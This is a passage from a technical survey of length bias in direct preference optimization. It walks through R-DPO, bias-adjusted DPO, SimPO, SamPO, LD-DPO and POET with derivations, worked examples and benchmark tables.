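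This prevents a model from winning by writing past the limit, but the score now also measures how well the model follows length limits. A Llama 2 70B model trained with plain DPO won 4.6 percent of comparisons and exceeded the limit 65.8 percent of the time. Training on pairs with word limits raised the win rate to 13.6 percent and lowered the violation rate to 7.1 percent. Among answers within the limit, the win rates were 13.5 and 14.6 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from following the limits.

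### The held-out gap

As a fourth check, Ferrara and colleagues measure the implicit reward's accuracy, which is how often it agrees with annotators on held-out pairs. This doesn't require a judge to read new answers. The held-out gap is the accuracy on pairs in which one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, minus the accuracy on the remaining pairs. If the policy has learned the annotators' preference for length, it should predict their choices better when the lengths differ this much, which makes the gap positive.

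On MultiPref, adding a bias term to the loss reduced the gap from about 0.1 after standard DPO to between 0.00 and 0.05. The reward model used as judge was less informative here, because its scores for the larger model's variants rose almost in step with their average answer length.

Ferrara and colleagues treat a gap near zero as a sign that the bias is gone, as long as accuracy on the other pairs doesn't fall. But if longer answers are sometimes better, an unbiased policy could have a positive gap. A negative gap is also hard to interpret. With a length penalty, they found a gap of −0.04 and concluded that the policy had come to prefer shorter responses.

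A policy can favor longer responses even if it is less accurate on pairs with a large length difference than on other pairs. In MultiPref, the longer response wins about 73 percent of the pairs with a large length difference. Suppose a policy ranks the longer response first in 65 percent of the pairs where that response won and 46 percent of those where it lost. The policy then ranks the longer response first in 60 percent of these pairs overall, and its accuracy on them is 62 percent. If its accuracy on the other pairs is 66 percent, the gap is −0.04.

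### Removing a bias or moving it elsewhere

Even with a perfect measure of length bias, we would not know what else a correction changed. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reducing a reward's reliance on length can increase the policy's use of another feature, such as sounding confident. They call this reward bias substitution. A correction can also go too far and remove something that made answers better.

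Suppose a developer removes the credit for length from a reward that credits both length and confidence. Assume that the reward is linear in these two features, that one standard deviation of length was worth a reward of β, and that length, confidence and accuracy are normally distributed in the reference policy's answers. Under the optimal policy, removing the credit shortens the average answer by one standard deviation. It also lowers average confidence and average accuracy, each by a number of standard deviations equal to its correlation with length (a negative correlation means a rise).

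| Reference policy | Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Bias removed |
| B | −0.4 | 0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | Bias moved to confidence |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

Now suppose the developer tests the edited reward on a fixed set of responses from other models. The responses, their true quality and the reward's scores are the same in all three cases, so the test results are too. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a fixed distribution can distinguish these outcomes, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often corrections fail.

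The held-out gap has this limitation because it uses fixed pairs. A length-controlled win rate avoids it because it is based on the policy's own answers, but it doesn't show whether confidence or another feature has changed.

To tell the outcomes apart, a developer needs to sample answers from policies trained with and without the correction. They then only need to measure the change in true quality and in every other feature that might be exploited. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and repeating the test with at least two reference policies. The test can rule out that exploitation has moved to another feature only if it measures that feature, and it still needs a trustworthy measure of quality, such as factual accuracy.

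Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None supplied the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed without shifting to another feature, though some of the methods may well have worked. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, and in two of those, the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 reported better quality in the policy's own answers but didn't report enough about other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the quality of the policy's answers changed.

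The main training experiment in the paper used online reinforcement learning, so it isn't direct evidence about DPO. A length penalty shortened a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and shortening the answers may have hurt accuracy in ways unrelated to confidence.

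The closest evidence for DPO comes from Ferrara and colleagues. With a strong length penalty, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the length-adjusted rate of Markdown use rose to 70 percent, compared with 62 percent after standard DPO.

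## Adding a length penalty to DPO

The simplest way to discourage long answers is to penalize the policy for every token. In RLHF, a developer can subtract this penalty from the reward model's score. DPO has no such score, so Park and colleagues added the penalty to the objective from which DPO is derived and obtained a new loss, called R-DPO. It can shorten answers considerably with little reduction in win rate. But quality still falls when the policy drifts too far from the reference model, and too strong a penalty teaches the policy to prefer short answers.

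### From the penalty to the loss

Let |y| be the number of tokens in response y and α the charge per token. The quantity to maximize is now

average of [r(x, y) − α|y|] over the policy's own responses − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The derivation follows the same steps as for DPO, with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of r(x, y). The optimal policy is

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp([r(x, y) − α|y|]/β) / Z(x).

Each extra token therefore multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(−α/β). At α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, 100 extra tokens make a response about 22,000 times less probable than an equally good shorter one. Halving β squares that factor, so the same α penalizes length more when β is smaller.

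Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + α|y| + β log Z(x).

The judge's choices depend on r, not on the developer's charge, so r is what goes into the Bradley-Terry model. The Z(x) terms cancel as before, but the lengths don't, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ( margin + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) ).

### Why the length term has a plus sign

A longer chosen response makes the term in brackets larger and the loss smaller, but this sign doesn't reward the model for length, because the lengths of the two labeled responses are fixed. Training can lower the loss only by changing the margin, and the length term determines how large a margin is needed to reach a given loss.

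If judges prefer one response to another 80 percent of the time, the best margin for DPO is the log-odds of that preference, 1.39. With α = 0.01, if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the length term adds 1 and the policy needs a margin of only 0.39. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the length term is −1 and the policy needs a margin of 2.39. The policy therefore learns less than it would under standard DPO when judges prefer the longer response, and more when they prefer the shorter one.

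The gradient shows the same thing. DPO weights each pair by σ(−margin), and R-DPO weights it by σ(−margin − α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|)). At the start of training the margin is zero, so with α = 0.01 the weights are:

| Chosen response | Length term | Weight in R-DPO | Weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens longer | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens longer | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Same length | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
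| 100 tokens shorter | −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 300 tokens shorter | −3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Park and colleagues describe the length term as a separate learning rate for each pair. That description fits the early steps of training, but a learning rate would change only the speed of training, while the length term also changes the margin at which training would settle.

The length penalty matters even in the dialogue data, where chosen responses are only 4 tokens longer than rejected ones on average, because the lengths within individual pairs differ much more than that. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 104 tokens.

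### Shorter answers at about the same win rate

Park and colleagues used different values of α in different experiments, and some of the values they give look like misprints.

| Experiment | α as given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, answer lengths | 0.01 | Slightly longer than the fine-tuned model's |
| Summaries, answer lengths | 0.05 | Slightly longer than the fine-tuned model's |
| Dialogue, win rates | 0.005 and 0.01 | Close to 20 percent above DPO at matched length |
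| Summaries, win rates | 0.2 and 0.5 | Close to 15 percent above DPO at matched length |
| Dialogue, two epochs | 0.1 | Higher final win rate than DPO, with almost half the length |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-2 model | 0.05 | 269 tokens against 276 for DPO |

For the summaries, an appendix lists α values of 0.02 and 0.05 instead of 0.2 and 0.5. The smaller values are more plausible because at α = 0.5, a pair whose chosen summary was 10 tokens longer than the rejected one would start with a weight of 0.007 and have almost no effect on training. The 0.1 given for the two-epoch run may also have been 0.01.

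The comparisons at matched length don't isolate the penalty's effect, because the penalized models also used a smaller β and had moved further from the reference policy. Their answers were about as long as those of DPO at β = 0.5. When β was the same, the penalty raised win rates slightly on dialogue and lowered them slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The penalty is therefore useful because it lets a developer use a smaller β without getting much longer answers.

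GPT-4's judgments may have understated that benefit. For the summaries, Park and colleagues used the prompt whose only criterion is coverage of the important points, and GPT-4 had favored longer summaries than people did when given that prompt.

The two-epoch dialogue run is the most favorable result for the penalty. With it, length hardly grew at first, the win rate improved throughout, and the final model's KL divergence from the reference policy was less than 40 percent of standard DPO's. The comparison used a single run of each method, evaluated on 256 prompts. On UltraFeedback, with the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, the penalty made almost no difference to the MT-Bench score, which was 6.50 with it and 6.48 without.

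A shorter answer can win without being more accurate. In one dialogue prompt, the user asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul truck. The DPO model's answer goes off topic, from buying a driver's manual on Amazon to plastic packaging. The R-DPO model says in two sentences that renters need a license and 2.5 years of driving experience. GPT-4 preferred the R-DPO answer to the one in the dataset, although the experience requirement seems to be invented.

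The answers are also much longer than the theory predicts. In the earlier calculation for the dialogue data, where labels depended only on length, each token was worth a reward of 0.000647. A charge of 0.01 is about 15 times that. At β = 0.1, the optimal average length would be

1 / (1/79.6 + (0.01 − 0.000647)/0.1),

or about 9 tokens. Either training stops far short of the optimum or the assumption about the labels is badly wrong. In both cases, a developer has to find α by trial and error.

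### Quality still declines with drift

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a length penalty prevents overoptimization by training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR with and without the penalty. In both cases, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The penalized models had higher win rates after adjusting for length, but they did worse than standard DPO where the KL constraint was weak. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the penalty changes the trade-off between divergence and win rate but does not prevent overoptimization, and might make it worse.

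The form of the loss suggests why. The objective penalizes the length of every response the policy could write, but the loss contains only the lengths of labeled responses. As in DPO, any change in the policy that doesn't affect the margins doesn't affect the R-DPO loss either.

In the earlier example with three responses and two conflicting labels, suppose y₁ is 100 tokens longer than y₂. At α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the loss is smallest when y₁ is 22,000 times less probable than y₂, regardless of the probability of y₃. The unlabeled response y₃ could therefore be a thousand tokens long and still have nearly all the probability. In a real network, the penalty affects unlabeled responses only because their probabilities depend on the same parameters as those of the labeled responses.

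Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that a strong penalty made the implicit reward fall with length on the preference pairs, but the reward still rose with length on the models' own answers. As with standard DPO, though, that rise is only weak evidence of a preference for length.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the penalty didn't prevent the decline at β = 0.01 either. At β = 0.05, the penalized model won 58.0 percent of the GPT-4 comparisons on dialogue and standard DPO won 71.1 percent, but a learned reward model rated the penalized model slightly higher.

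A preference for length could explain the GPT-4 result. The gap between 58.0 and 71.1 percent is 0.58 in log-odds, and MultiPref's annotators favored much longer answers by 0.99. But the reward model was trained on preference data and might also favor length, so its result is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The penalty could also have made the answers worse in a way that only one judge detected.

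### Repeating DPO with a length penalty

Controlling length matters more when a developer runs DPO several times. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds on openchat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. In the second and third rounds, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt and a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference policy, so the KL penalty didn't apply to drift from earlier rounds.

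The first round used existing responses. It had no length penalty because the resulting model's answers were about as long as those of leading models. The later rounds used a length penalty with α = 0.02. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and average response lengths in characters.

| Model | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
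| Round 1, no penalty yet | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, penalized | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, penalized | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, never penalized | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

Without the penalty, answers grew to nearly three times the length of GPT-4 Turbo's and contained meaningless repetition. The penalty kept length almost constant over the last two rounds while win rates kept rising.

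The penalized model led by 5 points after the length correction but trailed by 7 before it, so whether it is better depends on which win rate one trusts. The correction is least reliable when, as here, one model's answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's. On two other benchmarks, the penalized model also scored higher than the model trained for three rounds without a penalty: 7.02 to 6.41 on MT-Bench, and 20.7 to 18.1 percent on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. However, a single round of ordinary DPO scored 22.1 percent on Arena-Hard, higher than either.

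The length penalty may also have hurt performance in mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 73.7 to 66.4 percent in the second round, when the penalty began. Penalizing length could discourage the model from writing out its steps. But Liu and colleagues report no GSM8K score for the unpenalized rounds, so the second round of training could have caused the drop by itself. They also distinguish length from verbosity. A per-token penalty penalizes the tokens in a necessary calculation step as much as those in a repeated sentence, and they suggest training a reward model to penalize verbosity directly.

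### Learning how much to correct

R-DPO requires a developer to choose α in advance. Ferrara and colleagues instead estimate the size of the correction during training, with a method called bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO). It uses their extension of the Bradley-Terry model, in which annotator k has a bias θₖ toward responses with an attribute δ. The bias adds to the reward and doesn't affect Z(x), so the DPO derivation goes through unchanged and gives

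−log σ( margin + θₖ[δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻)] ).

R-DPO is the special case of this where δ is the number of tokens and every annotator has the same fixed bias α. One can therefore read α as the assumption that each extra token adds α to an annotator's log-odds of choosing a response.

For length, Ferrara and colleagues set δ to 1 if a response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in the pair, and to 0 otherwise, so the correction is the same whether the gap is 100 tokens or 500. If neither response is that much longer, the bias term is zero and the pair trains the policy exactly as in DPO.

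The votes don't determine how much of the annotators' shared preference is bias, so how much of it the bias term fits and how much the policy fits depends on how training proceeds. The bias term starts at zero and has a learning rate of 0.01, thousands of times higher than the policy's, so it fits much of the preference before the policy does.

How the learned preference is divided between the bias term and the policy can change with the settings. In a test on the responses signed with first names, the bias term removed 93 percent of DPO's shift toward women's names at one policy learning rate and 72 percent at a rate four times higher. The learned bias was almost the same in both runs, but at the higher rate the policy learned part of the preference before the bias term could absorb it.

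### Fixed and learned corrections on MultiPref

Ferrara and colleagues compared the two corrections on MultiPref, where 227 people judged 10,461 pairs, with four people judging each pair. Removing ties left 30,847 judgments. They first fine-tuned each model on the responses that most annotators had chosen, then trained it for 1,000 steps at β = 0.1, with three random seeds per method. For R-DPO they used α = 0.005.

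Two versions of the bias term were tested, one with a single bias shared by all annotators and one that adds an individual deviation for each annotator. The last column of each table is the held-out gap, the difference in accuracy between pairs whose responses differ greatly in length and other pairs.

For Qwen2.5 0.5B:

| Method | Average tokens | Added length removed | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
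| Before preference training | 289 | | |
| DPO | 385 | 0% | 0.126 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −0.040 |
| BA-DPO, one bias | 341 | 45% | 0.019 |
| BA-DPO, individual biases | 335 | 51% | 0.001 |

For Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Average tokens | Added length removed | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 310 | | |
| DPO | 378 | 0% | 0.095 |
| R-DPO | 317 | 89% | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO, one bias | 344 | 50% | 0.034 |
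| BA-DPO, individual biases | 347 | 46% | 0.046 |

A third model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results for BA-DPO, which removed about half of the 82 tokens that DPO had added.

R-DPO removed more of the added length, but its gap turned negative. The accuracies behind that gap show that the policy had come to prefer shorter responses, which the negative gap alone doesn't prove. In a single run of the smaller model, R-DPO's implicit reward agreed with annotators on only 46.9 percent of the pairs with a large length difference. Annotators preferred the longer response in about 73 percent of such pairs. Assuming the policy ranked the longer response first at least as often when annotators had preferred it as when they hadn't, it ranked the longer response first in at most 43 percent of these pairs.

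The penalty did little to reduce drift here, unlike in the two-epoch dialogue run. In the smaller model, the KL divergence per token was 0.033 nats for DPO and 0.035 for R-DPO. Multiplying by average length gives about 12.7 nats per answer for DPO and 10.9 for R-DPO. BA-DPO's divergence per token was about the same as DPO's.

Ferrara and colleagues also ran the smaller model once with α = 0.02, using an earlier reference policy whose answers averaged 295 tokens. The trained model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and a reward model scored them below the reference policy's answers. On pairs with a large length difference, accuracy fell to 28.7 percent, close to the 27 percent the policy would get by always ranking the shorter response first. The rise in Markdown use to 70 percent also occurred in this run.

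The assumption behind α helps explain the collapse. At α = 0.02, a 300-token difference alone should make annotators choose the longer response 99.8 percent of the time. If they choose it only 73 percent of the time, the policy can match their choices only by giving the longer response a margin of about −5. The same α imposes a much larger penalty on MultiPref, where answers run to hundreds of tokens, than on short summaries. This reasoning doesn't predict every case, since Phi-2's answers on UltraFeedback were also long and hardly shrank at α = 0.05.

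### Why the learned term removes only half

A single bias shared by all annotators settled between 0.77 and 0.81 in the smaller model and between 0.69 and 0.71 in the larger one. An estimate from the raw votes would be 0.99, but it would count every win by a longer response as bias. Starting the bias at 0.99 instead of zero made little difference. It fell to 0.84 and produced a similar policy.

Part of the remaining growth in length probably comes from pairs the bias term doesn't apply to. In 41 percent of the judgments, neither response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and the policy still learns any preference for length in those judgments. Some of the growth may be worth keeping.

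Accounting for which annotator cast each vote changed the policy little. The policy isn't given the annotator's identity, so only the part of the bias that annotators share can affect what it writes. Giving each annotator an entirely separate bias worked much worse, removing only 17 percent of the added length. Each of the 227 biases received few updates, so their average moved too slowly to absorb the shared preference.

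BA-DPO can also correct for attributes other than length. With Markdown as the attribute, it reduced the held-out gap from 0.066 to almost zero in the smaller model and roughly halved it in the larger one. But a developer has to name each attribute in advance, and leaving one out can weaken the correction of another. In the experiment with signed responses, the simulated annotators favored names associated with Black people as well as names associated with women. Correcting for both preferences removed 89 percent of the shift toward women's names, compared with 28 percent when the loss corrected only for the preference for women's names. In the latter case, the model still chose names associated with Black people almost 99 percent of the time.

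## Changing how the loss counts tokens

R-DPO and BA-DPO keep DPO's implicit reward and add a separate length correction. Other methods change the implicit reward itself. In DPO this reward sums a log-ratio for every token, so a longer response contributes more terms. Some alternatives average over the tokens, and others count fewer tokens from the longer response. Most produce shorter answers than DPO, but their results vary between tests. Averaging also breaks the link between the loss and the KL penalty.

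### One pair under five losses

Write a for the log-ratio of a single token, |y| for the number of tokens in a response, and s for the number of tokens in the shorter response of the pair. DPO gives each response an implicit reward of β times the sum of a over all its tokens. The alternatives use:

- Length-normalized DPO: β times the sum of a over all tokens, divided by |y|
- SamPO: β times the sum of a over s tokens drawn at random from the response
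- LD-DPO: β times the sum of a over the first s tokens, plus wβ times the sum over the rest, with w between 0 and 1
- POET: β times the sum of a over the first s tokens

The loss is still −log σ(margin). Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and every token in the rejected response has a log-ratio of 0.02. In the first case, every token in the chosen response also has a log-ratio of 0.02. In the second, its first 100 tokens have a log-ratio of 0.04 and the other 200 have 0.01. In both cases, the log-ratios sum to 6 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one. The table below gives the margin divided by β.

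| Method | Even log-ratios | Strong start |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4 | 4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0 | 0 |
| SamPO, average over draws | 0 | 0 |
| LD-DPO, w = 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| POET | 0 | 2 |

Only LD-DPO and POET depend on where in the response the log-ratios are high. This may help if the early tokens matter most. But if the longer response is a math solution with its answer in the last line, POET never trains on that line.

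Under all of these changes, training on the labels still affects when the model stops. A response finishes with an end marker, which normally counts as a token. POET cuts off the longer response's marker and keeps the shorter one's. If the shorter response is rejected, training makes the model less likely to stop there. Labels that favor long responses can therefore still lengthen answers, even when the loss compares equal numbers of tokens.

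### Averaging the log-ratios

Differences between averages are far smaller than differences between sums, so length-normalized DPO needs a much larger β. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, which introduced SamPO, tests a version that multiplies the averages by the mean length of the two responses (200 tokens in the example).

With this version, a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model's answers averaged 283 tokens, compared with 372 after DPO and 262 before preference training. This version removed about 80 percent of the increase in length seen with DPO. Its length-controlled win rate was 14.5 percent, against 15.0 percent for DPO, so measured quality fell little or not at all.

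Length-normalized DPO is also used in work that isn't about length. Curci and colleagues used it for all their DPO runs on model-generated pairs. They cite Tülu 3, a 2025 recipe for open post-training, as evidence that the length-normalized loss outperforms the original and reduces length bias. They didn't compare the two losses, so their experiments don't show how much normalization helped with length.

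Other shortcuts remain. With pairs from only two models, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly differed by about 27 percent from its value on the original dataset, although the benchmark gains were smaller. Curci and colleagues then used a classifier to try to tell chosen from rejected answers to grade-school math problems by formatting alone, using features such as bold text and hash marks. It rated a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83 percent of the time for a pair of OLMo 2 models whose answers were almost equal in length, and 100 percent of the time for another pair of models. Dividing by length does not make such features harder to learn.

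### What averaging gives up

DPO can ignore the term β log Z(x) in the reward because it is the same for both responses. Dividing the reward by length turns this term into β log Z(x)/|y|, which differs between a 300-token response and a 100-token one. Length-normalized DPO leaves it out anyway, so its loss no longer follows from the KL-regularized objective, and β is no longer the penalty per nat of divergence.

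Suppose a judge likes a 300-token response and a 100-token response equally. The DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of zero, where the two responses have equal log-ratios, so the odds of one against the other stay as they were under the reference policy. In length-normalized DPO, a margin of zero requires only that the average log-ratios per token be equal. If both averages are 0.02, the 300-token response becomes about 400 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, and the 100-token response about 7 times as probable. The odds therefore shift about 55-fold toward the longer response, even though the margin is zero.

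With −0.02 per token, they move 55-fold toward the shorter one. This second case may be more common, since preference training often lowers the probability of both responses, and it could partly explain why averaging shortens answers. If so, the shortening is partly a side effect of falling probabilities rather than the result of removing a bias.

### SimPO drops the reference policy as well

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, go a step further and average the policy's own log-probabilities, with no reference policy. For one pair, the loss is

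−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ ),

where γ is a target margin. They recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. One of their reasons is that a model generates text from its own probabilities, not from log-ratios. Among the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had a chosen response with a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

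Suppose the 300-token chosen response averages a log-probability of −1.0 per token and the 100-token rejected response averages −1.2. At β = 2, SimPO's rewards are −2.0 and −2.4, so the chosen response leads by 0.4, 0.6 short of a target margin of γ = 1. If SimPO summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, the totals would be −300 and −120. To match the rejected response's total, the chosen response would have to average −0.4 per token, which means raising the typical token probability from 37 to 67 percent. Meng and colleagues argue that this pressure to inflate the probabilities of long responses leads to degenerate text.

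Training still pushes a pair's lead higher after it reaches the target margin, γ. The margin only shifts the logistic curve, so a pair whose lead is exactly γ still has half the maximum weight. IPO, in contrast, pulls the lead back once it has passed its target.

Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately on four models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For the two Mistral models, it also includes results without the averaging.

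| Model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 15.1% | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 18.2% | 22.0% | |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | |

Without averaging, SimPO models produced long, repetitive text. This is strong evidence that SimPO needs averaging, but not that DPO does, because DPO's reference policy already offsets much of the effect of length. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with averaging.

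However, SimPO's answers were hardly shorter than DPO's. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, they averaged 1,825 characters, compared with 1,837 for DPO and 1,899 before training. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO lengthened answers from 1,571 to 1,833 characters while the length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1 to 72.4 percent. Meng and colleagues call this minimal length exploitation, which is fair for Llama but less so for Gemma, where answers grew by 17 percent.

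Other researchers have had mixed results with SimPO. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, repeated the best published Llama 3 run with the same data and settings and got a length-controlled win rate of 51.9 percent, close to the released model's 53.7 percent and about twice the starting model's 26.0 percent. With other data or settings, SimPO can make a model worse. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance*, it improved Llama 3 8B Instruct more than DPO did, but it lowered the Tulu 2 model's length-controlled win rate from 10.0 to 7.8 percent and its accuracy on grade-school math from 40.6 to 29.6 percent.

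The same paper trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on the Anthropic dialogue data. Answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens, and some were just "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred them to the fine-tuned model's answers 78.9 percent of the time, so a judge can reward excessive brevity too.

### What is left to hold SimPO near its starting point

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of SimPO from a different objective, in which the policy maximizes average reward plus τ times its entropy (the average of −log π over its own responses). The steps are the same as for DPO, and the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/τ). Averaging over tokens and the target margin don't follow from this derivation. Çağatan and Akgün call both empirical additions, as averaging is in DPO.

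The entropy objective has the same optimum as DPO with a reference policy that assigns every string of tokens the same probability. Such a reference does not protect against nonsense, and it strongly favors length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many strings of 301 tokens as of 300. If all rewards were equal, nearly all the probability would go to the longest strings allowed. This also shows why SimPO needs averaging.

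To explain why SimPO usually works, Meng and colleagues point to small learning rates, varied preference data, and the tendency of language models to keep what they already know. They also warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

Çağatan and Akgün add that the reference policy may matter less in DPO than the derivation suggests. For each pair, it affects the loss only through log[π₀(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)], a fixed number that DPO subtracts from the trained policy's log-odds. In a DPO run on Pythia 1B, the batch averages of this number stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant such as γ might replace it.

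But batch averages can hide large differences between pairs. If the reference policy gave the two responses in the SimPO example the probabilities above, the number would be −180, or +180 with the labels reversed, and these average to zero. Most of this variation comes from length, so a constant can replace the reference policy only after averaging over tokens has removed it.

### SamPO and random draws

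The expected sum over s random tokens is s times the average log-ratio, so in expectation SamPO is length-normalized DPO scaled by the shorter response's length. Sampling also adds noise. If log-ratios vary between tokens with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of 100 tokens' log-ratios drawn from 300 has a standard deviation of about 8, twice the gap of 4 that the method removes in the example. This noise averages out over many pairs, but it makes the signal from each pair less reliable.

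*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* nevertheless favors sampling over averaging, arguing that averaging hides the variation among tokens. On the Tulu 2 model, SamPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than averaging (17.6 percent against 14.5), but its answers were 56 tokens longer. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SamPO reduced the average answer length from 422 tokens under DPO to 375 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.2 to 32.0 percent.

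SamPO also did well where DPO had collapsed, on the UltraFeedback pairs whose chosen response is shorter. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 with SamPO and 40.6 with DPO. With the small Pythia model, its effect on length depended on the data:

| Training data | Method | Average tokens | Win rate against the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | DPO | 250 | 74.5% |
| Dialogue | SamPO | 113 | 82.8% |
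| TL;DR | DPO | 54 | 61.0% |
| TL;DR | SamPO | 70 | 65.7% |

In an independent test by Ferrara and colleagues, SamPO's answers on MultiPref were as long as DPO's or longer, which is less surprising given the TL;DR result. Yet SamPO had a smaller held-out gap than DPO in both models (0.088 against 0.126, and 0.061 against 0.095). This gap measures how much better the implicit reward predicts votes when lengths differ greatly.

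SamPO's implicit reward thus seems to have learned less of the annotators' preference for length, while the policy's responses stayed as long as before or grew longer. This is consistent with the argument about ties, because a loss that compares averages doesn't fix the odds of long and short responses. Ferrara and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

### Discounting or cutting the extra tokens

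LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, keeps some of the signal from the longer response's extra tokens. At w = 1 it is standard DPO, and at w = 0 it drops the extra tokens, as POET does. They compared it with DPO, SimPO and SamPO on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
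|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 6.6% (220) | 6.7% (266) | 7.3% (246) | 8.8% (259) | 10.4% (208) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 23.5% (452) | 25.5% (487) | 26.4% (471) | 26.1% (484) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 8.4% (167) | 12.6% (235) | 10.0% (194) | 14.6% (200) | 16.8% (144) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% (326) | 40.2% (393) | 39.1% (374) | 40.8% (368) | 44.0% (308) |
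| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 7.6% (173) | 10.2% (204) | 12.1% (181) | 10.9% (187) | 12.1% (155) |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 34.1% (373) | 35.6% (437) | 35.1% (430) | 37.1% (399) | 40.9% (356) |

In every row, LD-DPO's answers were shorter than the starting model's, and its win rate was the highest or tied for highest. But Liu and colleagues tried ten values of w for their own method and generally one standard setting for each of the others. SimPO is sensitive to its settings, so the comparison probably understates how well it can perform. The table is also an outside test of SamPO and SimPO, and its results mildly favor SamPO, which was ahead of DPO in all six rows, though often by less than a point, while SimPO was ahead of DPO in three.

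On Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering w from 1 to 0.5 made answers much shorter, and lowering it further shortened them only slightly. Quality was highest at 0.5. The extra tokens in longer responses therefore contain something worth learning, which is a reason not to discard them completely.

Liu and colleagues also applied the discount to only one side of the pairs. Discounting only long chosen responses shortened answers by 41 tokens, discounting only long rejected ones shortened them by 42, and discounting both shortened them by 85. This doesn't fit well with their theory that verbosity comes mainly from long chosen responses. One might even expect discounting long rejected responses to lengthen answers, since it weakens the training against those responses. It may shorten answers instead because DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected response, including the marker that ends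 it, and the discount makes that reduction smaller.

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced POET to give early tokens more influence, not to control length. It does this by cutting both responses to the length of the shorter one. They argue that the first tokens matter most during generation, because everything later depends on them, and that the implicit rewards of DPO and SimPO don't reflect this. They report gains of up to 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 from adding POET to DPO or SimPO. The results for LD-DPO at w = 0 suggest that the cut would also shorten answers, but that a partial discount might do better.

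### Quality against distance from the starting model

Like DPO's loss, all of these losses depend only on differences between labeled responses, so probability can move to responses outside the data without changing the loss. POET constrains the model even less than DPO does, because the tokens it cuts off don't enter the loss. We therefore have no theoretical reason to expect these methods to stop quality from rising and then falling as KL divergence grows, as it does with DPO.

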